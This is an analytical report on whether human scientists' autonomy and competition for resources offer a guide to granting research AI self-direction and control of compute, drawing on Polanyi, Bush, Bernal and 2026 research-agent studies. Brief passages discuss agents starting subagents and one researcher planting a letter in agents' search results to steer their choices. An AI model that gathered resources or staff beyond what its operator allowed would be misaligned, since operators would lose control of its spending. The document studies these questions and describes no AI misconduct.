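# Autonomy and Resource Seeking Among Human Scientists as an Analogy for Research AI

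## What is being compared: self-directing scientists and research AI

Research AI refers to AI systems that carry out several stages of research themselves, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up the results. Anyone who runs such a system has to decide how much to leave to it, and can consult the long record of human science. Many scientists hold that research goes best when researchers choose their own problems. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the American science administrator Vannevar Bush made influential arguments for this view in the mid-twentieth century. If freedom served human science well, is that a reason to give it to research AI?

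Scientists who run their own laboratories compete for money, instruments, staff and influence, sometimes at the expense of the research. Some people find this history reassuring because science flourished anyway. Others take it as a warning about what capable AI systems would do with the same freedom. Both readings depend on what "freedom" means, and the usual word, "autonomy", covers several things that an employer or funder can grant separately.

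### Three freedoms in one word

Self-direction is a researcher's freedom to choose which problems to work on. A biologist who heads a university laboratory exercises it when she decides for herself to study why some bacteria survive an antibiotic that kills their neighbours. If she worked for a drug company that asked her for a compound to kill one particular bacterium and left the rest to her, she would no longer have self-direction, but she would still have freedom of method, which is the freedom to decide how to pursue a problem that someone else has set. Control of resources is separate from both. It is the power to obtain and spend money, instruments, computing power or staff, and she uses it when she hires a researcher, buys a microscope or asks a foundation for more money.

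An AI system can have each of these too. It has self-direction within machine learning if its operator (the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it) tells it to find a question worth studying in that field and then study it. It has freedom of method if the operator asks it to make a program run twice as fast without saying how. It has control of resources if it can rent more processors on the operator's account or start more instances (running copies of the model) to work under it.

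People often have one of these freedoms without the others. A pure mathematician may have complete self-direction and a budget that barely covers travel, while the director of a large telescope spends millions a year on questions that visiting astronomers bring. Evidence that mathematicians do well when they pick their own problems therefore has little bearing on who should control the telescope's budget. Mistakes also affect different people. A badly chosen problem mostly wastes the researcher's time and the funder's money, whereas a group that captures an instrument prevents other groups from using it.

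### Who pays for a laboratory

A laboratory head is never completely self-directing, because she depends on others to pay for her research. Her university usually provides a salary and rooms, and she applies for grants to cover most of the rest. A funder, typically a government agency or a charity, awards a grant for a specific piece of research over a fixed term, often three to five years. In her application, she describes the problem, the method and the budget. The funder sends it to other scientists in the field, who score it against competing applications. This process is called peer review, and journals use much the same procedure to decide which papers to publish.

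Much of a scientist's grant money goes to wages for students and junior researchers. Some instruments, such as particle accelerators, cost too much for any single group, so many groups share them and a committee of scientists divides up the hours based on written proposals, as with grants. When a grant runs out, the scientist applies for another, and the reviewers look at what she published with the last one.

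Economists would call the funder a principal and the scientist an agent. The principal delegates work to the agent, who knows more about it. The biologist can tell better than her funder whether her project was promising when she proposed it, and whether a year without results means bad luck or little effort. Her interests also only partly overlap with the funder's. She may prefer a safe paper that helps her next application, while the funder would rather pay for a risky experiment. Peer review partly helps by giving the funder the judgement of people who understand the work, but the reviewers belong to the same profession and some of them want the same money.

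An operator and its research AI have the same relationship, with the operator as principal and the AI as agent. In computing, "agent" also means a program that takes actions to pursue a task rather than only answering questions, and the systems described below are agents in both senses. These relationships can form a chain. A scientist who delegates part of a funded project to an AI system is both the funder's agent and the system's principal. The reviewers who approved her plan assessed her record, which provides little evidence of how the system will behave.

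### What research AI does in late 2026

The fullest published account of a system that goes from idea to paper is *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026). It describes The AI Scientist, which works in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. A person names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of research ideas, discards any that a literature search shows are too close to existing work, writes code, runs the experiments, plots the results and drafts a paper. To test its papers on human reviewers, the team gave it only the broad theme of a conference workshop on the limitations of deep learning, then submitted three of the resulting papers with the organisers' consent. One scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew it afterwards,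 as planned, and judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference.

That was partly self-direction within the theme, but people filtered the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but when a laboratory head chooses a problem, a large part of what she does is decide which of many possible studies deserves attention. In the version of the system that starts from human-written code, people also supplied the standard for choosing, by instructing the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper".

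The team kept control of resources. Each experiment in the more open-ended version could run for at most an hour, and the later stages ended when the computing budget ran out. The team's automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system could run more experiments. A human group that noticed this about its own work would apply for more computing time.

In a second case, from biology, people were more visibly involved. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in May 2026) presents a system of the same name that coordinates several AI agents to find new uses for existing drugs. The researchers gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, then proposed and ranked ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. It chose the approach of helping certain cells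 at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris, and proposed thirty drugs that might do so. People tested the top five, replacing the test material Robin had suggested with beads that were easier to get, and returned the data for analysis. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment and a second round of drugs, which included ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment that nobody had suggested for this disease. Robin's analysis put the improvement at 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put it at 1.75-fold. The lower figure still favours the drug, but the difference would matter in planning a trial.

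The project's own descriptions vary on how much of this to call autonomous. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that people executed the physical experiments while "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The preprint claimed to automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". A later version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), is more modest and names hypothesis generation and data analysis. The modest version is the better description because the researchers chose the disease, and that choice is the part that corresponds to self-direction.

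In Google's Co-Scientist, which *Nature* published on the same day, a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent then divides computing power among worker agents that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Robin's account describes no such supervisor allocating computing power. The supervisor controls resources on a small scale, though it serves the scientist's goal. Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop.

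All these systems began with the models of 2025 or earlier, and more recent figures come from inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI followed this on 18 November with a second report under the same main title. It estimated how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them with no human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the results:

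| Tasks, by the time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents.

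A person assigned each of these tasks, so the figures show how far an agent can get when, unlike a self-directing scientist, it chooses only its methods. According to the September report, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

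The agents use a lot of resources. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, and by October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. Using resources doesn't in itself give the agents control over how they are allocated. However, OpenAI's counts include subagents started by the agents that researchers launched, and an agent that starts others to do part of its work is, in a small way, taking on staff.

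Other evidence points to the same division of labour. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions (*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, 2026). These categories only roughly match self-direction and freedom of method, because Anthropic counts the choice of approach as planning, and most of the sessions were not scientific research. Academic scientists behave similarly with a chatbot, with one exception. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 of them and found that they typically brought their own specific research questions and asked for help refining them, but often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions.

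A few systems have gone further. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, one called SAGA can revise its goal when early results suggest that the original is unproductive. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) describes running about 5,300 agents with instructions to find their own research direction. He wanted to see whether they would follow a letter advising them to avoid projects that other agents had already taken. He placed the letter among their search results and rewrote it about fifty times to make it more effective. The agents were therefore nominally self-directed, but Fantl was trying to influence their choices through what they read beforehand, much as supervisors influence doctoral students.

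King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that present systems, like those described here, usually work within domains that people chose and rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important. King is no sceptic about automation. He built Adam, a robot that by 2009 was selecting and physically carrying out its own experiments on yeast genes. He grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 4 system runs a whole research programme and frames subsidiary questions, but people still specify the high-level goals, the resources and the ethical limits. Only a level 5 system identifies the important problems itself. King also distinguishes autonomy from ability. A level 3 system may make an important discovery, a level 5 system may produce trivial work, and an operator may limit a very able system's autonomy for reasons of safety or law.

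### When an analogy carries its conclusion over

Nearly all research AI works on problems that people assign to it, so there is little direct evidence of what it would do if it had broad freedom to direct its own work or could enlarge its own budget. This is the main reason to look at evidence from human scientists, and much of this report therefore relies on an argument by analogy.

An argument by analogy starts from a case in which some result occurred, points to similarities with a second case, and concludes that the result will occur there too. The conclusion carries over only if the second case has the features that produced the result in the first, so the number of similarities matters little. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a certain enzyme. It is reasonable to expect the same in people if they have that enzyme and it helps regulate their blood pressure. It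 is irrelevant that rats and people both have two eyes, and if the drug cannot bind to the human enzyme, the prediction fails however similar the two species are in other ways.

Someone who argues from free scientists to free research AI therefore has to show that freedom improved human science, which is disputed, and explain why. Perhaps it helped because researchers know things about their problems that no funder could learn in time. Research AI may well share that advantage, since an agent that has watched a training run for a week has followed details its operator never read. Perhaps it helped because thousands of scientists with different training and hunches spread themselves over many problems. Thousands of instances of one model might all favour the same few, and the comparison is especially weak here because AI systems can be copied and work quickly. Or perhaps freedom worked because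 scientists faced the consequences of their choices, since a researcher who spends ten years on a problem without results can lose her grants and her career. An AI system has no career to lose, so an operator who believed this explanation would want some substitute in place before letting it choose its own problems.

How well the warning from laboratories' pursuit of resources applies to research AI also depends on why laboratories pursue them. If laboratory heads chase grants mainly out of vanity, we can't infer anything from this about a system without vanity. If they chase grants because money is useful for almost any line of research, the warning carries over more easily, because computing power is similarly useful to research AI, as the rising scores of Lu and colleagues' papers suggest.

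## The case for letting researchers choose their own problems

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued that thousands of scientists who each choose their own problems are cooperating closely, even though they seem to work separately, and that nobody could organise them better from above. He contrasted them with a chess team, whose members would win just as many games if they were isolated from one another, because no player's moves depend on a teammate's. Isolated scientists would eventually run out of problems worth solving, because new ones come from other people's results.

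### A jigsaw puzzle in full view

Polanyi explained this cooperation by comparing it to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If they divide the pieces and work separately, hardly any of one helper's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a copy of the whole puzzle, the group will do little better than its best member would alone. They will do far better working on one puzzle in sight of each other. Each helper watches a section of the completed patch and keeps a particular set of pieces in mind, and whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible.

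Publication lets each scientist see what others have found and respond to it, a process Polanyi called mutual adjustment. He regarded a market as a special case in which people adjust to prices. But he thought the motives differed, because prices give traders a reason to economise, whereas scientists follow the standards of their profession. He even advised scientists to accept some waste of materials and assistants if it led them to a deeper problem.

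Polanyi's argument against a director starts from the fact that nobody has seen the finished picture. The work can therefore only advance one step at a time, and it will go best if the person most competent to take each step decides on it. That person changes with every new piece. A director who made all the decisions would replace the helpers' judgement with his own, so the group could achieve no more than he could alone. He concluded that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill.

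The jigsaw analogy doesn't fully support so strong a conclusion. A director who only moved helpers from a crowded corner of the puzzle to an empty one would leave nearly every decision to them, and might well speed up the work. Polanyi also assumed that each scientist was already making the best contribution he could. Helpers can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, but scientists may argue for years about whether a result is right. Someone has to judge, and Polanyi's account of who does so makes his idea of freedom much stricter than it first appears.

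### Freedom under scientific opinion

No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but most can judge work slightly outside their own speciality. A crystallographer can assess some chemistry, and a chemist can assess some biology. Polanyi called these areas overlapping neighbourhoods. They form chains that run from astronomy to medicine. Because the scientists at each link agree on what counts as good work, roughly the same standards hold throughout. He called this shared judgement scientific opinion. No single person holds it, and each scientist trusts most of it at second hand.

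Scientific opinion determines who gets university posts, which papers journals print and which textbooks succeed, and Polanyi wanted it to steer grants towards the most promising people and subjects. Scientists also use it to decide what to ignore. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up an astonishing amount of energy when they struck a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the result and nobody bothered to repeat them. Polanyi thought the physicists were right to ignore the result. Yet he also wanted scientists to reward originality, and he saw the tension between conformity and dissent as essential to research.

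A scientist has to earn self-direction. Polanyi believed that nobody can write down the methods of research in full, so a novice has to learn them by working with a master, as an apprentice learns an art. Afterwards the scientist has no superior, but still depends on the opinion of other scientists for a post, money and an audience. Polanyi accepted that they would sometimes suppress good work. Hartl reports in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* that other scientists once rejected Polanyi's own theory of adsorption (how molecules stick to surfaces), which later turned out to be true, and that Polanyi said he had no complaint. Hartl adds that Polanyi wanted professors to have permanent appointments, which would protect their independence once they had completed their training and won the approval of other scientists.

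He also limited the scope of his argument, writing that he had "merely set aside" the vast amount of work that industrial and government laboratories do. Most of the research AI described above belongs to a company or works towards a practical goal someone has given it. An operator who cites Polanyi as a reason to let such a system choose its own problems is applying his argument to research he left out of it.

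### Two failures of foresight

In January 1945, someone on the *Brains Trust*, a BBC discussion programme, asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, converting mass into energy as the theory describes. Polanyi conceded that he and Russell should perhaps have done better, but his main point was that Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he began, since building it required a dozen or more other major discoveries.

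That is hard to dispute, but the bomb came from a secret government project with a fixed goal, and in January 1945 its leaders knew what they were building. The story is good evidence that nobody could have directed Einstein towards a useful result in 1905, but it gives no reason to think that directing research fails once the basic discoveries have been made.

Polanyi also objected to a more modest kind of planning. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to British universities, asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, who signed the request, worried that universities were filling posts according to fashion. Polanyi argued that universities should appoint the ablest person available, regardless of subject. Manchester had done this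 with its chair of physics, and four successive professors had brought it spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, each a rare subject at the time.

The Society's committees met anyway, and Polanyi helped draw up the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. Darwin called the reports "rather disappointing". A year after the request, the Society sent universities a letter that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research. One was a school of analytic chemistry. This should have concerned Polanyi as Manchester's professor of physical chemistry, but nobody there ever mentioned it to him.

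Polanyi took this as near-proof that science cannot be planned, since he thought no group was better qualified to plan it than the Royal Society. I think it shows only that universities ignored the advice of a committee that had no money to spend and included members who doubted the whole exercise. Advice from a funder with a budget would have been harder to ignore.

The planners whom Polanyi opposed, such as the physicist J. D. Bernal, could also point to the achievements of Soviet science. Polanyi replied that the detailed Soviet plans were never carried out, and that most Soviet physicists, chemists and mathematicians worked to the same standards as their Western colleagues. Hartl objects that this largely restates Polanyi's view. If every success in a planned system is credited to scientists who escaped the plan, it is hard to say what evidence could count against him.

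### Bush's promise of public benefits

Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, also recommended freedom, but he was answering a president who wanted to know what science could do for the country. Bush had directed the agency that organised much of America's research during the Second World War. He told the president that the country should remove its rigid wartime controls on science, because broad progress comes from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects of their own choice. In return he promised better health, more jobs and stronger defences.

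He agreed with Polanyi that nobody can predict the results of a particular piece of basic research, by which he meant research done without thought of practical ends. But he thought it statistically certain that some fraction of such research would prove highly useful. Suppose a funder supports 500 projects, each with a 1% chance of a major practical benefit, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, even though the funder can't predict which. But if all 500 projects depended on the same idea, they would all fail if it was wrong.

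Bush proposed a new national foundation to distribute the money, and set out five fundamentals for it:

1. Funding should be stable over a period of years, so that scientists can begin long-range programmes.
2. The people who run the agency should owe their places only to their interest in its work and their ability to promote it.
3. The agency should pay outside organisations through contracts and grants, and have no laboratories of its own.
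4. The universities and institutes that receive the money should keep control of their policy, staff, methods and the scope of their research.
5. The agency should answer to the President and Congress, with the usual audits and reports.

The fourth principle gives freedom to institutions, so a university could still tell its scientists what to work on, although Bush clearly hoped it wouldn't. He also thought the later stages of research could need direction. Penicillin reached wounded soldiers in time because the government had coordinated its development, though without dictating how each laboratory did its work. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years after Bush's report, in a somewhat different form than he had proposed.

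Bush and Polanyi disagree mainly over what the public can expect in return for supporting science. Polanyi held that science advances by following problems of its own, and that any practical benefits are incidental. He called trying to guide research towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical", and thought universities should ask the public to support science because people want to understand the world. Bush offered the public something closer to an investment. His version is easier to hold to account, since taxpayers can ask after twenty years whether the benefits have arrived. A company relies on the same reasoning if it lets an AI system choose its own problems in the hope that some of the results will be profitable.

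### Whether the premises hold for research AI

The two arguments share four premises: knowledge of what to try next is dispersed among the people doing the research, results are unpredictable, competent judges can tell good work from bad, and researchers independently notice different openings and act on them without waiting for orders. There is a strong case that each premise holds for research AI, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

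Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) make the most direct attempt to apply the argument from dispersed knowledge in *A Society of Researchers*, citing Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made a similar argument about markets. They reason that a supervisor who assigns every task must know in advance which questions will prove productive, and that no one knows this. So they built Research City, a community of about ten thousand AI researchers. A few hundred of these are principal investigators, each of which can lead a group of about a hundred agents. A human "mayor" announces a budget and a broad subject, the investigators decide whether to propose anything, and a panel of AI judges ranks the proposals for funding. The mayor controls the pool of computing power but assigns no tasks.

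The mayor first asked for better ways to pretrain language models, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and named no technique. The investigators converged on building a large model out of a smaller trained one. One group found a small gain but couldn't say whether the computing power used to train the small model should count against it. Another group, which had no part in that work, proposed to rebuild the whole experiment with that training included. It reported that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other groups that tested the claim have not all agreed, and the mayor has invited proposals to settle the question.

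Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to decide in advance that the accounting was the problem. That is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it against a planner with the same computing power. A planner could also have read the first group's paper, in which that group openly raised the question.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) does offer a comparison, using a system that resembles the jigsaw quite closely. Nine agents share a record of every experiment, including failures, criticise one another's proposals before using computing power on them, and regroup when a line of work stops producing improvements. Across 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team reached an average percentile of 74.4 on leaderboards of human entries, while the strongest rival, Autoresearch, reached 66.1 with the same experimental computing power. In tuning the training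 of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a level that Autoresearch needed 65 to reach.

Autoresearch is a single agent that follows one line of search. Its defeat suggests that several agents that can see each other's work do better than one, which is the less controversial half of Polanyi's argument. The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because the biomedical averages have standard errors of six to seven points. Polanyi would want the agents tested against a team of the same size working under a director. People also set the task and the measure of success, so the agents were free to choose only their methods.

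A critic might add that AI changes the problem of dispersed knowledge, since a supervising system can read every agent's notes, which no human director could do for a whole field. The best reply is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist yet, because nobody has run the experiments that would produce it.

The argument from unpredictability applies more easily to AI because it depends less on who does the research. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe a case from the work of Krenn, a physicist who builds software to design experiments, and two colleagues. The software produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, the researchers still couldn't explain the underlying idea. No supervisor could have told the software to use an approach that people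 struggle to understand even afterwards. But people had chosen the goal, a more sensitive detector, and their choosing it did no harm. The case therefore supports letting AI choose its methods. It would support letting AI choose its problems only if people also couldn't predict which problems were worth solving, as they couldn't with relativity.

AI might even be a better judge of research than Polanyi's scientists. He needed long chains of overlapping specialists because each of them knew so little of science as a whole. A language model has learned from papers in almost every field, so in principle it could directly compare a proposal in astronomy with one in medicine. It has also learned much of its judgement from examples instead of explicit rules, roughly as Polanyi thought apprentices do. But an apprentice also watches a master abandon experiments that are never published, and a model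 can't learn about those from papers.

There is little evidence yet that AI judges have the taste this requires. Research City uses separate AI judges for a proposal's method, value and boldness. The boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower than the others did on a 100-point scale, and Asaria and colleagues can't yet tell whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh. Human taste is also hard to explain, as Polanyi argued. More than a hundred heads of research groups have rated over 4,000 AI-generated ideas in one of Krenn's projects, but Krenn and Champion still can't say what makes an idea interesting.

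Independent initiative is easy to arrange in a limited sense. Investigators in Research City may refuse to bid, and their refusals are recorded with reasons. When the mayor issued an open call with no set subject, they chose topics unrelated to their earlier work, which is closer to self-direction than anything in The AI Scientist or Robin. The designers also gave the investigators different dispositions, so that some avoid popular approaches and others try to refute published results. It is less certain that this makes them independent in the way Bush's statistics require. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that seem separate may share a model and its errors.

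### Curiosity as something to compute

A system could satisfy all four premises and still have no reason to prefer one problem to another. Krenn and Champion think artificial scientists will need something like the motives of human ones, and want philosophers to help define curiosity, interest and surprise in terms a machine can calculate. Programmers can already give an agent a simple form of curiosity by rewarding it for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well. Such agents have learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores.

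How surprising an observation is depends on how surprise is defined. Krenn and Champion discuss two common measures. Shannon's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer assigned to an observation before making it. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changed the observer's beliefs. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's new probability times log₂(new probability ÷ old probability).

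Suppose a researcher thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a trial raises this to 90%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Then suppose she reads ten digits from a device she knows to be random. The exact sequence had a probability of one in ten billion, so its surprisal is about 33 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because her beliefs about the device don't change. A self-directing system that sought surprisal could spend its whole budget on noise. Seeking Bayesian surprise avoids that mistake, but a large change in belief about something trivial would still score highly.

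Krenn and Champion draw on a psychological account of interest, in which people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel they could understand it. They also wonder whether competition or an artificial limit on its lifespan might motivate a machine. Yet they expect people to keep setting the "grand directions" of science and deciding how to allocate resources, partly because those decisions involve ethics and the needs of society. Their artificial scientist would follow its own curiosity within limits that people set.

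Asaria and colleagues go further towards letting machines choose their own aims, for reasons of safety as well as discovery. They prefer to give an agent a purpose, such as advancing its field, because an agent with a fixed goal may pursue it at the expense of everything the goal leaves out. An agent with a purpose can count a negative result, or a reasoned decision to stop, as success. In one test, they asked a group of agents to prove tighter limits on the Ramsey number R(5,5), a quantity in mathematics, using proofs that a person could check by hand. The group found no such proofs, said so, and explained where each method got stuck. This is encouraging, but one case can't establish that the agents reported their failure honestly because they had a purpose.

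Others would grant AI less autonomy. Törnberg wants institutions under human control to set research goals while agents choose their own hypotheses and methods, although he would leave some room for open-ended exploration. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI scientist must be able to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the cost of testing before anyone gives it autonomy, because laboratories and money for testing become the bottleneck as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce. Polanyi's advice to tolerate waste in pursuit of a deeper problem suited a professor with a few assistants, but following it would be expensive for a system that can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon.

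### Tool or citizen

Polanyi described science as a republic, which raises the question of whether an AI system could ever belong to it. The Cosmos Institute essay *AI and the Republic of Science* treats this as a question of standing, meaning recognition as a participant whose claims deserve consideration. It distinguishes a tool, which extends what its user can do, from a citizen, which exercises its own judgement and can change the community's standards. The essay leaves the question open, but points out that scientists also certify what counts as knowledge, through review, replication and debate, and that a machine can produce true statements without winning their agreement.

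The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that supports treating research AI as a tool. He imagined an induction machine that discovers regularities in a simplified world. Its makers would have to build in some idea of what is relevant or interesting, and so would have interpreted the world for it. On this view, a system that seems to choose its own problems is still acting on its designers' preferences.

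In Polanyi's account of apprenticeship, human scientists also get their first standards from others. They learn them from their teachers, and the best scientists go on to change them. This suggests that we can't decide whether a researcher is a citizen by asking where its first interests came from. It matters more whether the researcher can come to see that some of its standards are mistaken and persuade others with good reasons. An AI system that always ranked problems by the scoring method its makers gave it would fail this test, however many discoveries it made.

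Polanyi also expected independent scientists to take an equal share of responsibility for the authority that all scientists obey, for example by judging others' work as well as submitting to their judgement. Törnberg has set up an experimental journal, MoltJournal, in which AI agents write and review papers while their operators remain responsible. He would also let agents earn editorial authority through a record of good decisions, subject to independent appeals. This resembles an apprenticeship, but the agents would still work on priorities set by people, however good their record, while Polanyi's apprentices eventually chose their own problems.

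## The case for public direction and accountability

In Polanyi's account, scientists answer to one another, and the public that pays for their work has no say in what they study. The people who wanted to plan science thought this was indefensible, because research costs money that could go elsewhere and its results change the lives of people who had no part in it.

### Bernal and the planners

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer in London and a committed Marxist, set out the case for planning science in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He didn't think the scientists of the 1930s were free in any useful sense, because generals and company directors were already steering their work. By his estimate, Britain spent about a tenth of one per cent of its national income on research. Much of the government's share went to preparing for war, firms kept their results secret, and laboratories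 repeated one another's work because they had no good way of learning about it. Bernal wanted the country to spend five to ten times as much on research and to direct that research at human needs.

Bernal thought a plan for science had to be flexible, since discoveries would keep upsetting it, and that working scientists should help draw it up. He did not want officials to specify each laboratory's experiments. Polanyi aimed his jigsaw puzzle argument at a director who makes every move himself, but Bernal's planner seems more like someone who moves helpers from a crowded corner of the puzzle to an empty one.

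The argument does not depend on Marxism. Scientists can judge whether a proposed study of a tropical parasite is sound, but their training gives them no special authority on whether research on parasites matters more than research on galaxies.

### Lysenko

Bernal admired Soviet science, which gave his opponents their best example. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their environment. In the early 1930s the Soviet government wanted better grain varieties in a fraction of the time plant breeders said they needed. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, could not honestly promise this, but Lysenko did. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko told the national academy of agricultural sciences that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report.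 Institutes then dismissed geneticists, and universities stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko dominated Soviet biology until the mid-1960s.

Bernal responded by defending Lysenko in print in 1949, which did not help the case for planning. A better reply is that a government can set goals for research without ruling on questions of fact, as the Party did in biology. The Soviet state also set goals for physics, but it mostly let physicists decide what was true, and they built an atomic bomb and launched the first satellite.

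The reply is partly right, but goals and facts are harder to separate than it assumes. Soviet officials first set an impossible deadline, which favoured Lysenko because he was willing to say he could meet it. They ruled on heredity only later. An operator who rewards research AI for reaching a target could make the same mistake without having any opinion about the science. Törnberg therefore wants safeguards that keep scientific conclusions independent of the outcomes sponsors prefer.

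### A foundation the President could not control

In the United States, the dispute was about who would run a science foundation. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had been proposing bills to organise research since 1942. He wanted the President to appoint the foundation's head and wanted non-scientists to help oversee it. He would have spread the money across the states, supported the social sciences, and made the public the owner of patents from research it had paid for.

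Bush wanted scientists to have far more control, and some of his advisers went further. Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model* describes a panel led by Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, that proposed a self-governing foundation with its own endowment, which Congress would add to only at long intervals. Bush instead wanted the foundation funded through the annual budget, but he still wanted its board to choose the director.

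In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan, and President Truman vetoed it. Under the bill, the President would have appointed twenty-four part-time members. They would have elected an executive committee, which would have appointed the director. Truman objected that this put national policy and large public funds in the hands of essentially private citizens, many of whom would work for the institutions applying for grants. He wrote that the plan implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". He turned instead to a trusted aide. *Inventing US Science Policy* (Blanpied, 1998) credits this aide with designing American science policy as it now stands.

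The 1950 act that created the National Science Foundation let the President appoint both the director and the board, with the Senate's consent. By then, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for nuclear science, the Department of Defense for military science and the National Institutes of Health for medical research, so the foundation mainly supported pure research in universities. Bush had wanted one broad agency under scientists' control, but the country got several, most of them with a practical mission that elected politicians had chosen.

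### The bargain and its weak point

Most public research still follows the resulting bargain, in which politicians set the budget and the broad aims, and scientists choose problems and methods within them. Congress, for instance, funds cancer research without specifying which genes to study. A biologist proposes to study a particular gene, and other biologists judge her proposal.

Scientists had told the public that if it paid for pure research, the resulting technology would meet the full range of society's needs. Stokes called this bargain Faustian because decades later the public could point to unmet needs, including some that the new technology had created, and withdraw its support.

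Stokes also thought that Bush had exaggerated the conflict between understanding and use. Louis Pasteur wanted to know what microbes do, but also to stop milk from spoiling and sheep from dying of anthrax. According to Stokes, these motives were so mixed in Pasteur's mature work that nobody could understand the science without knowing its uses. Pasteur took up the diseases of silkworms because a French senator asked him to. His career is good evidence that someone else's practical aim can lead to fundamental discoveries, at least when the researcher is free to trace the problem to its causes.

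### Weinberg's criteria

The bargain doesn't include a rule for how politicians should divide money between fields as different as oceanography and particle physics. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took up this problem in his 1963 essay "Criteria for Scientific Choice," after federal spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. The National Institutes of Health included the essay in *Science, Public Policy, and the Scientist Administrator*, an anthology for officials who manage research.

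Weinberg thought that panels of specialists could say how well a group would do its research but were poor judges of whether anyone should do it, because they shared the same enthusiasms. On such a panel, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted to add scientists from neighbouring fields, which would make use of the overlapping expertise that Polanyi had described. His criteria start with whether a field is ready for progress and has able people. They then ask what it offers to technology, to society and to the sciences around it. He tried them on five fields:

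| Field | Readiness and people | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Excellent | Very high | High |
| High-energy physics | Excellent | Low | Almost none, unless East and West built an accelerator together |
| Nuclear energy | Good | Wide | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Able people, but no clear way to attack the main problems | Strong links with one another | High |
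| Crewed space flight | Able people, but unknown effects on the body | Low | Low |

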